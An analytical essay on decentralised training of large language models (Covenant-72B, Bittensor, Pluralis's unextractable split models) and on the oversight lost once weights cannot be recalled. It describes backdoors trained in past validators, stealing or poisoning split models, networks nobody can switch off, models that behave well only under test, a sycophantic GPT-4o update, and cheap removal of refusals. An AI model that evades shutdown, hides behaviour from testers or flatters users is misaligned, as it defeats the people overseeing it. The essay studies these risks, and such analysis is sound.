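Marin 535B is about as open as a centralised project can be. The non-profit lab Open Athena put the architecture, the data and a prediction of the result on GitHub, where anyone can follow the training as it happens (Hall, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, 2026). A team of ten runs it on Nvidia GPUs at the cloud company CoreWeave. The hardware is 11 Nvidia GB200 NVL72 systems, or 792 GPUs, according to *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu. The foundation of Nvidia's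 chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated them, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The project therefore depends on one donor and one cloud company. Testers may still learn more from it than from a decentralised network, because they can see what went into the model and how it changed during training.

Federated learning spreads out the data and the computing but keeps a central server. The server's operator can end the training but cannot make a participating hospital delete its copy of the model.

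Covenant-72B comes closest to being fully decentralised, because anyone with suitable hardware could contribute without approval. The details of the training method determine how much central control remained.

### How training works over slow connections

During training, a program gives the model a batch of text and calculates how to adjust each weight so that the model predicts the text better. These adjustments are called gradients. To use many GPUs, developers commonly give each group of GPUs its own copy of the model and its own batch. The groups average their gradients after each batch so that all copies stay identical.

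The exchange is quick inside a data centre but far too slow over an ordinary internet connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a single exchange for DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion weights, would take about eight days at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second. Training needs about 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years.

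Low-communication methods make the exchanges rarer and smaller. Many build on DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used SparseLoCo, which is derived from DiLoCo. One round of their training went as follows.

1. Every participant starts from the same shared model and trains a private copy for 30 steps on its own share of the data, without contacting anyone.
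2. The participant subtracts the weights of its trained copy from those of the shared model. The result is one number per weight, showing how far that weight moved.
3. It adds what it left unsent in earlier rounds, keeps only the largest of these numbers, rounds them coarsely and uploads them.
4. It stores everything it didn't send, including the rounding errors, for the next round. This is called error feedback.
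5. Every participant downloads the others' uploads, averages them and applies the average to the shared model. Since all of them do the same calculation, they all end up with the same new model.

In symbols, let θ be the shared model, θᵣ the copy that participant r has trained, and eᵣ the participant's unsent remainder. With R participants, one round is

Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

sᵣ = Q(Top-k(β·eᵣ + Δᵣ))

new eᵣ = β·eᵣ + Δᵣ − sᵣ

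new θ = θ − α·(s₁ + … + s_R)/R.

Top-k keeps the k largest values in each group, and Q rounds them. Covenant AI set β to 0.95, so old remainders slowly fade. It set α, the size of the shared step, to 1 for most of the run.

Error feedback matters because the compression is so severe. Suppose a participant may send only one value out of four, and its differences in the first round are 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2. It sends the 0.9 and stores the rest. In the second round the differences are 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Without error feedback, the participant would send the first weight's change again, and if this pattern continued, the second weight would never move. With the stored values added (and β set to 1 for simplicity), the totals are 0.6, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.1, so the participant sends 0.9 for the second weight, which covers its changes from both rounds.

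The real run divided the weights into groups of 4,096 and kept 64 values from each. Each value's position in its group takes 12 bits, because 2¹² is 4,096, and the rounded value takes 2 more, so a group needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 values at the usual 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. The model has 72.7 billion weights, according to *Covenant-72B* (2026), an article by the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz. A full update at 4 bytes per weight would be about 291 gigabytes, and compression reduces that to about 2 gigabytes. Because participants also exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, total traffic was about 1/4,400 of what full updates after every step would have required.

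These savings reduce the model's quality somewhat. The copies drift apart while they train alone, and the average of several good models is not always as good as one model that saw all the data. In the DiLoCo experiments, copies could train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, but the loss grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one participant to eight was equivalent to dividing the computing power by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 participants would need about six times the computing power of a centralised run, since 10,000 is roughly 8^4.4 and 1.5^4.4 is about 6. This is a long extrapolation from small experiments.

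### What the Covenant-72B run achieved

Covenant AI, a company working on blockchain-based training, trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens and released it in March 2026. The company used Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own token, TAO, for AI-related work. Bittensor consists of subnets, each with its own task and payment rules, and Covenant AI ran Subnet 3.

Although the run was open to anyone, each participant was expected to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, data-centre chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Participants were therefore more like small data centres than volunteers with gaming computers. At least 70 contributed over the whole run, but each round counted contributions from an average of 16.9 participants and a maximum of 20. If each participant brought the minimum, the largest rounds used about 160 GPUs.

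Because Covenant AI did not vet the participants, it needed a way to judge their work. Its software, Gauntlet, relied on a validator, a computer that scored updates and chose which to include. The validator measured the model's loss, meaning how badly it predicts text, on a small sample before and after applying an update. If the loss fell, the update had helped. This did not require repeating a participant's training, as the spot checks described earlier would.

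A participant could still cheat by copying someone else's good update. To catch this, the validator gave participants different (though partly overlapping) data and compared each update's effect on the participant's own data with its effect on other data. An update trained on the assigned text should improve the model's predictions most on that text. If it helped more on other data, the participant got a negative score. The validator tested only some participants each round, so it also kept a running ranking. The software scaled each update relative to the median size, so nobody could dominate the average by sending enormous numbers.

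Gauntlet seems well suited to catching participants who skimp on work or crudely sabotage the model. It would be weaker against a participant who did honest work but also trained in a hidden behaviour triggered only by a rare phrase, because the update could still lower the loss on ordinary text and so earn the participant a reward.

Lidin and colleagues report that participants computed for 20 minutes per round and spent 70 seconds communicating, so their GPUs were busy 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size, the figure was 82.1%. The 94.5% is hard to reconcile with the connection speeds they give, at most 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At those speeds, uploading 2 gigabytes takes 145 seconds and downloading 19 other updates takes about ten minutes, so the GPUs would have been busy only about 60% of the time. The discrepancy would be much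 smaller if the limits applied to each GPU instead of each participant. In either case, the method works over the internet, but perhaps not over most home connections.

The table gives the accuracy of Covenant-72B and four other models, before any chatbot training, on three standard tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects. HellaSwag tests whether a model can tell how an everyday description continues, and WinoGrande tests whether it can tell what an ambiguous word refers to.

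| Model | How it was trained | Weights | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Internet, open participation | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 80.6 | 75.9 |
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, approved contributors | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| Psyche Consilience | Internet, approved contributors | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 | 63.7 | 57.0 |
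| LLM360 K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 82.9 | 76.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 84.3 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B is a big advance on earlier decentralised models. It beat Llama-2-70B by 1.5 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, after training on about half as much text. Consilience, an earlier model from the start-up Nous Research, scored no better than chance on the same test.

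But Meta released Llama-2-70B in 2023, and it still did better on five of the seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran. They attribute the lower scores to differences in data and training recipe, which is plausible, but the same differences could explain the higher MMLU score. Covenant AI finished the training on higher-quality data, including instructions, code and mathematics, which improved results on the more complex tasks. A fair test of the method would be to train the same model on the same data in a single data centre, which nobody has done at this size. In *ImportAI 449*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) reasonably describes Covenant AI's model as a standard language model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is a little old-fashioned for 2026.

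The run also relied on central decisions throughout. No master server held the shared model, since each participant did the averaging itself. This avoids much of what Kryś and colleagues call algorithmic centralisation, but operational centralisation remained. Covenant AI wrote the software and set the cap of 20. It lengthened the training schedule when fewer participants turned up than planned, and reduced the size of the shared step when progress stalled late in the run. The validator decided whose work counted. All updates passed through storage run by a single company, Cloudflare. Covenant AI then trained the chatbot version separately. A decentralised network would need a way to make such decisions collectively, and quickly when a training run is going wrong.

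### The dispute over who controlled Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, a few weeks after releasing the model, Covenant AI left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, called the promise that no single entity controls the network "a lie". Three people jointly hold the keys needed to upgrade Bittensor. According to Dare, this triumvirate is a façade controlled by Jacob Steeves, one of the network's co-founders, who makes changes whenever he likes.

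Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant AI's subnets, taken away the company's power to moderate its own community channels, and declared its subnet infrastructure obsolete without consulting anyone. He also claimed that Steeves had pressured the company by selling large amounts of tokens during conflicts. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement, then recovered slightly.

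Steeves replied only indirectly, without addressing these claims. He wrote that the episode would lead to the first Bittensor subnets that "run headless", and that Bittensor would invent "lock-based subnet ownership". Under this plan, a team's claim to a subnet would depend on tokens it commits for a long time. Investors would see well in advance if the owner began to withdraw, and could move their support to another team. Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* that a governance upgrade called Conviction, which appears to be this plan or part of it, has since gone live. It should make a sudden exit harder, but it would probably also give the most influence to whoever can afford to lock up the most tokens, so someone would still be in charge.

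Dare's account gives one side of a dispute, and Dare's own conduct drew criticism. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that the departing team sold about $10 million of TAO. Whichever side is right, three people could change the network's software, and four days after the exit a replacement project designed by Steeves was running on the same subnet. Participants work for tokens, so anyone who can cut off the payments can effectively stop a training run without controlling any GPUs.

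Neither Steeves nor Dare could have withdrawn the finished model, however, because Covenant AI had published Covenant-72B's weights under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. A network can therefore be fairly centralised during training and still produce a model that nobody can withdraw.

### Whether decentralised training will catch up

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, about a thousandth of what the largest centralised runs used, such as the one for xAI's Grok 4. But the computation used in decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while that of the largest centralised runs was growing about 5-fold a year.

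If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20/5 = 4 each year. Since 4⁵ is 1,024, a thousandfold gap would close in about five years. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, until mid-2031, and concludes that decentralised training won't reach the frontier this decade.

Epoch AI does not expect slow connections to be the obstacle to larger decentralised training runs. Developers have not yet combined all the known ways of reducing traffic, and a model several times larger than INTELLECT-1 could already have been trained over the same connections. Computing power is harder to obtain. The largest active decentralised network it found, Covenant AI's, ran at about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, while a leading data centre could manage about 300 times as much.

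To estimate how far such networks might grow, Epoch AI looked at other projects that persuaded strangers to contribute computers. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins for medical research, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. Running at that rate for 100 days would be enough to train a model on the scale of the original GPT-4. The Bitcoin network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips would buy roughly a one-gigawatt data centre, enough for a frontier run in 2025. Neither comparison is exact. Kryś and colleagues point out that protein simulation is very different from AI training, and Bitcoin's specialised machines can't train models. People bought those machines because Bitcoin paid well, and an AI network would have to pay comparably.

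From these cases, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that growth at the current rate could last another three to six years. That period looks too long. At the current rate of 20-fold a year, runs would become 50 times larger in 16 months and 5,000 times larger in less than three years. In that time the frontier, growing 5-fold a year, would grow almost 100-fold. Even a training network as large as Bitcoin would then be at about a twentieth of the frontier's scale, with no obvious way to keep growing.

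The 2026 runs suggest the same. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per weight per token, which gives 4.8 × 10²³ operations for Covenant-72B. That is within the range Epoch AI had already reported for 2025. Keeping to the trend would have required a run of about 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2026, roughly 20 times larger. Huxiu gives 2.7 × 10²⁴ for Marin 535B, which ten people were training on one donated cluster. That is more than five times the compute that Covenant AI had gathered from at least 70 participants.

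Expectations in the field had been much higher. In July 2025, Kryś and colleagues counted about $145 million of investment in decentralised training start-ups, and reported a goal of matching o3, then one of OpenAI's best models, by the end of that year. In March 2026, the largest decentralised run produced a model close to Llama 2.

After Covenant AI left, Steeves announced that Subnet 3 would aim to train a model with a trillion weights. An April 2026 article by BlockEden.xyz describes plans to attempt this within weeks. A model of the same type as Covenant-72B, trained on as many tokens per weight, would have nearly 14 times the weights and need nearly 14 times the tokens, so training it would take about 190 times the computation. At the speed Epoch AI measured for Covenant AI's network, that would take more than three years. A model that uses only a small part of its weights for each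 token, as Marin 535B does, would need far less computation, but the network would still have to grow considerably.

The new project, Teutonic, also works differently from pooled training. *teutonic is live*, an article on the Bittensor community news site TAO Daily, describes a contest in which challengers submit complete models and validators test them on 10,000 samples. The model with the lowest loss collects all of the subnet's payments until another beats it. The contest began on 13 April with a model of 0.9 billion weights, less than a thousandth of the target size.

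A contest like this rewards good results and avoids having to combine updates from strangers, but each challenger must be able to train the entire model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, more than eight B200 GPUs can hold, and training requires extra memory on top of that. Teutonic could well produce good small models, but at a trillion weights it would favour whoever already owns a large cluster, which is the concentration of power that decentralised training was supposed to avoid.

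Other projects try to make smaller computers useful. Victor reports that Jon Durbin of Chutes, another Bittensor subnet, demonstrated training a 176-billion-weight model on four computers linked by the internet. The demonstration fell far short of a full training run, and coordinating four computers is far easier than coordinating hundreds.

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) goes further by dividing the model into blocks that learn separately. Each computer trains only one block, with its own version of the prediction task, so it doesn't need enough memory for the whole model. In the main experiment, a small model that predicts text byte by byte reached a loss of 1.359, compared with about 1.32 for a conventionally trained one. The training state for one block took 0.2 gigabytes, compared with about 100 gigabytes for the full set of blocks.

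That experiment ran on a single GPU. When Toth and Oprisa simulated slow and unreliable connections, the method still worked almost as well if 86% of updates arrived in time, but clearly worse if fewer than about 60% did. A test on computers connected over the public internet reached a loss of only 1.811. If the approach scales up, ordinary graphics cards could contribute to large models, but so far the evidence comes from models far too small to be useful. Splitting a model this way could also mean that no participant ever holds a complete copy, which other projects pursue deliberately.

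Even large improvements in these methods might not narrow the gap. Kryś and colleagues argue that the big companies can quickly adopt any technique that helps decentralised training, and they have more chips to use it on. The best open-weight models also come from companies with their own clusters. For now, a person who wants powerful weights is far better off downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro than joining a training network. This would change if those companies stopped publishing weights, and Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training would matter most in that case.

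A network can also download an open-weight model and improve it with reinforcement learning, instead of training one from scratch. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts takes most of the GPU time. Volunteers can do this on their own computers and send back only text, and using a copy of the model that is a few updates out of date does little harm. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 computers in this way to train QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion weights. The computers generating attempts supplied four times as much computing as those updating the weights.

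Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They are unsure whether decentralisation was the cause, since the same tests cast doubt on other reinforcement learning work. Prime Intellect returned to centralised training for its next model, INTELLECT-3. Decentralised training that starts from a published model still deserves more attention than attempts to train one from scratch, because the network only needs enough compute to improve the model and can begin a few months behind the frontier.

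## Models that no participant can copy or switch off alone

Covenant AI and Prime Intellect published the weights of the models they trained over the internet. Once weights are public, users have no reason to pay the people whose computers produced them. Alexander Long proposed a way around this, called Protocol Learning, in a post in October 2024 and a paper that December. Each contributor holds part of a model and earns sellable rights to use the model, but can never assemble the whole. Long's company, Pluralis Research, builds such systems and had raised $7.6 million by March 2025, as Long reported in *A Third Path* (2025).

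### Why the payments depend on secrecy

Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, describes these rights as digital credentials, each good for one use of the model. A contributor can use a credential or sell it. When someone uses one, the network takes it back and issues a new one to the contributors, who can sell that too, so they earn money for as long as people want to use the model. Those who join early would get a larger share for the same amount of computing, because they contribute before anyone knows whether the model will be any good.

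The credentials are valuable only if there is no other way to use the model. A network of scattered computers costs more to run than a single data centre. If one contributor leaked the weights, a company could run them in a data centre and undercut the network, making the credentials worthless. Contributors who expected this would not train the model. Long therefore requires the model to be unextractable, meaning that no participant or group of participants should be able to obtain a usable copy without using more computing power than it would take to train the model from scratch.

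Covenant AI's method gives every participant the entire model, so any of them can copy it. It also limits the model's size, since small computers can't hold a large one, according to Fortune's (2025) article on Pluralis. Splitting the model among participants also removes that limit.

### How old and new parts stop fitting together

A participant who holds one part of a model could still collect the others by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) tries to counter this by changing all the parts together at intervals, so that old parts don't fit new ones.

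Suppose a model has only two weights, 2 and 3, held by different people. It multiplies its input by both, so an input of 1 gives 6. At the next change, the first holder picks a random number, say 5, multiplies the 2 by it and tells the second holder to divide the 3 by it. Both holders then delete the 5. The weights are now 10 and 0.6, and their product is still 6, so users notice no difference. But an attacker who copied the 2 before the change and the 0.6 after it has a model that gives 1.2 instead of 6.

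In a real model, each part is a block of consecutive layers, called a stage, and it passes long lists of numbers to the next stage. The random number becomes a random table of numbers, or matrix, M. The first stage multiplies its last weights, V, by M. The next stage multiplies its first weights, U, by the inverse of M, which cancels it out:

(V·M)·(M⁻¹·U) = V·U.

For Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with about a billion weights, M has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, so an attacker can't feasibly guess it. Language models also have shortcuts that carry a stage's input past its calculations to its output. These make some weights depend on the changes at both ends of the stage, so an attacker can't match the stages one pair at a time. Participants learn the most recent change at their own boundaries and could undo it, but an attacker would still need every stage from within three consecutive changes.

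Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest and that an attacker controls only a small fraction p of the computers. The network assigns stages at random, and newcomers wait for two changes before they start. With S stages, R copies of each and n changes, the attacker's chance of collecting a matching set is roughly

n·(3pR)^S.

With ten stages, ten copies of each and a million changes (about a year at one change every 30 seconds), an attacker with 0.1% of the computers has a less than one in a billion chance of succeeding. With 1%, the approximation breaks down, and the full formula gives 76%. The real chance would be lower, because the formula assumes that computers are randomly reassigned to stages at every change, whereas the network would normally leave a computer where it is. Even so, the protection depends heavily on keeping any one attacker's share of the computers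 very small.

The changes themselves have little effect on a model's quality or speed. After 10,000 of them, Llama 3.2 1B and the smaller Qwen 2.5-0.5B predicted text practically as well as before. At the lower numerical precision common on GPUs, rounding errors built up until the models were useless, but keeping a high-precision copy of each stage on disk prevented this. With a change every 30 seconds, running Llama took about 3% longer and used 0.1% more bandwidth and 10% more GPU memory. Long and colleagues also tested the changes while training three sizes of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. The final losses were within 0.01 of those from ordinary training, and the run took 1.6% longer.

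They also tested what a thief could do with a complete set of parts that don't match. They combined layers of Llama 3.2 1B from different times, and the result was about as bad as an untrained model. Retraining it to roughly the quality of Meta's original took at least 60% of the computing needed to start from scratch, and reaching a slightly higher standard took about 80%. This doesn't meet Long's definition, since copying still takes less computing than training. It would deter an individual, but perhaps not a rival company that was going to train a model anyway.

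A cleverer thief could compare the values passed on for the same input before and after a change. In the small example, an input of 1 makes the first holder pass on 2 before the change and 10 after it. Dividing 10 by 2 gives the secret 5, and multiplying 0.6 by 5 recovers the original 3. Long and colleagues reply that inputs rarely repeat, and that the network could catch a participant who fakes repeated values by checking them against those from other copies of the stage. They ran their experiments on single machines, so nobody has yet tried these defences against real participants.

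### What Pluralis has built

In May and June 2026, Pluralis trained an 8.6-billion-weight model, Pluralis-8B, with the help of 330 outside computers, most of which had consumer GPUs. The system split the model into seven stages and gave each contributor one (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026). *Agora*, the paper describing the system, says that no single party ever possesses the full weights. This was true of the contributors, who could join only the middle five stages. But Pluralis could evidently have assembled the model at any time, because it ran the first and last stages, had its own computers in the other five, and stored copies of the stages for newcomers to download.

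The run apparently didn't use the changing parts either. It used AdamW, a common method of turning gradients into weight updates, which keeps a running average of squared gradients. Squaring a number loses its sign, so this average can't be carried across a change, and Long and colleagues used a different method for that reason. Of the 208 outside clients admitted, 106 joined more than once, and the software sent each arrival to whichever stage needed help, so a patient contributor might have collected several of the middle stages.

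### Whether such models would lower the risk

Long argues that, despite the dangers, Protocol Learning would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI because nobody could copy the model in bulk, people could change it only by collective decision, its training recipe would be public, and power would be less concentrated.

If nobody can copy the model, nobody can privately remove its safeguards and share the result, as people do with open-weight models. That would meaningfully reduce casual misuse, but organised theft would still be possible. Long and colleagues warn that security weakens if a large portion of the participants is dishonest, but a small group could be enough to steal the model. If the model has ten stages, ten participants who hold different stages can copy them at the same moment and have a working model, because parts from the same moment always fit together. They wouldn't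 be told which stage they hold, but they could try different combinations until one worked. A buyer might therefore need to bribe only ten people, and after one successful theft the weights could not be recalled. Splitting the model also doesn't stop a customer from training an imitation on its answers.

The second premise depends on who votes, which Long leaves open. Protocol Learning gives people ownership in proportion to the computing power they contribute, and Long accepts that those with more of it would have more influence. If votes follow ownership and owners can sell, a rich buyer could buy a majority of the votes. People whom the model might harm would have no vote unless they also owned a share. A network's formal rules may also not show who controls it, as with Bittensor, where three people held the keys to the software.

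The owners would also have a financial reason to vote for a permissive model. The network pays them when people use the model, which is why Long expects them to host and promote it. Each refusal may turn away a paying customer, and nothing in the scheme rewards refusing. AI companies also earn money from use, but they still train their models to refuse harmful requests, partly because courts, regulators and customers can hold them responsible. An anonymous owner of a thousandth of a model has much less reason to fear being held responsible. Tradable credentials also make it hard to ban abusive users, who can buy another credential.

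The case for public recipes is stronger. Strangers can't train a model together unless they know its design and data, and outsiders can then examine both. Commercial developers and most developers of open-weight models keep these secret. But openness doesn't remove all risk of hidden dangerous behaviour, although Long claims it does. A model can learn something harmful from data that looks innocent, and a participant can train in a hidden behaviour without changing the public recipe. Pluralis-8B's main protection was to check that contributors ran unmodified software. Pluralis Research's *Overview* of the system lists a defence against hostile participants as future work.

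Long's hope for less concentrated power assumes that a network's pooled computing power can outgrow any company's, so that developers gain more by cooperating than by racing. The comparison is with Bitcoin mining, which drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times as much as the 350,000 H100 GPUs that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw. AI networks are far smaller. Training Pluralis-8B took about 3 × 10²² operations, a sixteenth of what Covenant-72B needed. If a network did start to grow that large, Long notes that big companies could join with their own data centres and earn the largest shares. Such growth would also be dangerous, because a network with more computing power than any company could train a more capable model than any company has, and nobody could easily turn that model off.

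### The no-off problem

A few people can shut down a data centre by cutting its power. A decentralised network has no equivalent, which Long calls the "No-Off Problem" and regards as the most significant long-term risk of Protocol Learning. The model keeps running as long as the remaining participants can hold all its stages between them. To stop it, enough participants would have to give up the money they earn by staying, and potential newcomers would have to turn down the same money.

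Suppose 100 computers each hold one of a model's ten stages, with ten copies of each stage, and each computer independently has a 50% chance of leaving during a boycott. The chance that a given stage loses all its copies is 1 in 1,024, so the chance that any stage disappears is only about 1%. Each departure would also leave more income for the remaining owners, making it more profitable to stay. A targeted boycott could succeed with far fewer people. If the ten holders of one stage left together and nobody had a backup, the model would stop for good. But as long as one copy survives, the network can move other computers into a stage that is running short.

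Pluralis-8B gives some idea of how well such a network recovers when contributors leave. About two-thirds of the way through training, a large group left at once, and training recovered within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening. Over the whole run, contributors left 607 times and joined 669 times. Replacements were waiting, since 404 of the 612 clients that asked to join were never admitted. Contributors took part without receiving credentials in return.

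Pluralis could still have stopped the run by turning off the first or last stage or by declining to renew contributors' permission to take part. Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* reports that contributors passed data directly to one another in a 13-billion-weight test in September 2026, but Pluralis's *Training Architecture* describes a central service that still coordinates the computers. The no-off problem has therefore not yet arisen, though Pluralis is working towards the conditions for it. Its *Overview* requires that training continue, more slowly, even if a government revokes contracts for cloud GPUs at short notice.

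Outsiders might still stop a dangerous training run by sabotage. Long suggests that they could join repeatedly and contribute bad updates. If the network relies on deposits and spot checks, anyone with enough money could do this. In the earlier example, the reward is 10 and the deposit is 90. If the network checks one job in five, a saboteur who does no real work loses an average of 0.2 × 90 − 0.8 × 10 = 10 per job. A government could therefore submit 10,000 bad updates for about 100,000, and about 8,000 of them would get through.

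If every update had to carry a proof that the contributor computed it correctly, no poisoned update would get through, however much a saboteur spent. Outsiders would then be unable to halt training in an emergency by poisoning the model, and Long concludes that they might have to resort to physical measures, such as disrupting communications. No such proofs yet exist for training frontier models, so sabotage remains possible for now. It would work only during training, because a finished model no longer accepts updates.

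The table compares an unextractable model that works as intended with the two usual arrangements.

| | Company's servers | Open weights | Unextractable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can copy it | The company, or a thief | Anyone | A group that holds every stage at once |
| Who can change it | The company | Anyone, in their own copy | The owners, collectively |
| Who can stop it | The company, or a government that orders it to | Nobody can stop every copy | Enough participants, if they leave together |
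| Who can inspect the weights | The company and testers it admits | Anyone | Nobody, unless the protocol provides for it |

An unextractable model is a single system, so shutting it down stops it for everyone, whereas each copy of an open-weight model runs independently. In practice, an unextractable model might still be harder to stop. Kryś and colleagues point out that running an open-weight model at scale takes specialised chips, which are typically in data centres where a government can intervene. A true peer-to-peer network might have no place where a government could do this, and they know of no clear solution. Individuals can't remove an unextractable model's safeguards, so it is probably safer against misuse by individuals than an open-weight model of the same ability, but less safe than one on a company's servers.

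### What testers could still do

Anyone who can buy a credential can query an unextractable model, and no company can close the account of a tester whose findings it dislikes. This is useful for black-box red-teaming, especially because testers can also study the training data. Testers who need a version without refusals would have to persuade the owners to train one, and the network would have to stop other credential holders from using it.

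By design, outsiders can't do white-box testing. Long nevertheless claims that Protocol Learning offers "far stronger auditability" than releasing the final weights, because the whole training process is open. In the later paper, however, Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights, and that it could help those who want to host harmful AI services "without fear of takedown or forensic analysis". They suggest that a varied group of participants should monitor the model, enforce rules on its use and publish measurements of its behaviour. This would help to catch misbehaviour that shows in the outputs, but it can't replace examining the weights if a model behaves well only when it detects a test.

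A tester who joined the network would see only one stage of the model. The tester could read the values that pass through that stage and train a detector to recognise patterns in them, such as the one that accompanies a deceptive answer. Each change scrambles those values, but the tester would learn the changes at that stage's boundaries and could adjust the detector to match.

A protocol could give testers access to a model's intermediate values without giving them any part of the model. In Pluralis-8B, coordinating computers sent each piece of text through the model's stages in turn. These computers held no weights but had access to the values at all six boundaries between stages. A tester in that position could read those values and perhaps alter them to see how the answer changed.

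A thief could use the same access. A tester who sent the same text before and after a change could compare the values at a boundary, work out the change, and use it to make parts stolen at different times fit together. The network could pause the changes during a test or admit only trusted testers, but then somebody would have to choose the testers, as a company does now. Auditors could also assemble the model inside a secure enclave, though this would create the complete copy that the scheme is meant to prevent.

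Reporting a fault would be awkward too. A company can keep a report private until it has repaired its model. The owners of a jointly controlled model would have to agree on the repair, so many strangers might learn of the fault while it could still be exploited. Once the owners adopted the repair, though, it would reach every user.

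## What is lost once a model cannot be recalled

Once a model's weights are public, its developer loses several powers, including the ability to repair every copy. This loss is the main worry about proliferation, the spread of a capability to actors whom nobody can then stop from using it.

Whether a capability has proliferated depends on whether anyone can withdraw access to it, not on how many people use it. A company can close any account on its chatbot, even if it has a hundred million users, but nobody can take a model back from twenty strangers who have downloaded its weights.

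Nobody can recall a published paper that explains a training method, but its readers still need data, chips and skill to build a working model. Cheaper training weakens that barrier. A company also cannot recall weights that an intelligence service has stolen, but everyone else remains excluded while the service keeps its copy private, which it has good reason to do. If a thief posts the weights online, the result is the same as if the company had published them.

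The definition concerns capabilities, which usually spread through files. Publishing a weak model spreads little dangerous capability. If anyone could buy credentials for an unextractable model, it would spread a capability without giving anyone a copy.

### Four powers that a developer gives up

A company that runs a closed model can refuse a user, detect misuse, fix a fault in every copy and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute, lists much the same powers and describes their loss as permanent once the weights are public.

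Refusing a user can mean closing their account, checking their identity or putting a filter between them and the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers can supply such filters with open weights, but that anyone running the model can easily switch them off.

Misuse may be visible only across many requests. Somebody planning an attack might ask fifty questions that each look harmless. A company that receives all fifty might spot the pattern, but the developer of an open-weight model receives none of them. Casper and colleagues add that researchers struggle to find out how people use open models, which makes both harm and benefit harder to measure.

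OpenAI used the other two powers in April 2025, when outside evaluation showed that an update to its GPT-4o model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company restored the previous version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. The old copies would keep working, and so would the variants that other people had built from them, often in other countries. It can be hard to establish who is responsible for a fault in one of these variants.

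These powers protect the public only if the company uses them well, and users can trick closed models into giving harmful answers too. Publishing a model also does not remove the powers entirely, because a business that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can still monitor them and refuse to serve them, though the customers can move to another host or run the model themselves.

### Whether safeguards can survive release

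An open-weight model's refusals come from training, and further fine-tuning can undo them. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can do this to any model, so developers can only hope to make it burdensome. At present it is cheap, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai published in August 2026.

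Many misusers would not need to spend even that. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers the previous model in the series. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software and did not state a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did. CAISI regards these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only prompts and did not modify the weights.

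*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models in competition with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but their finding fits with what government testers have reported about other open-weight models.

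A developer who wants to know what a release could do should therefore test the model without its safeguards. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this at OpenAI before the company released its gpt-oss models. They acted as a well-equipped attacker and fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating a threat and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on contest problems that require breaking into a system to find hidden text.

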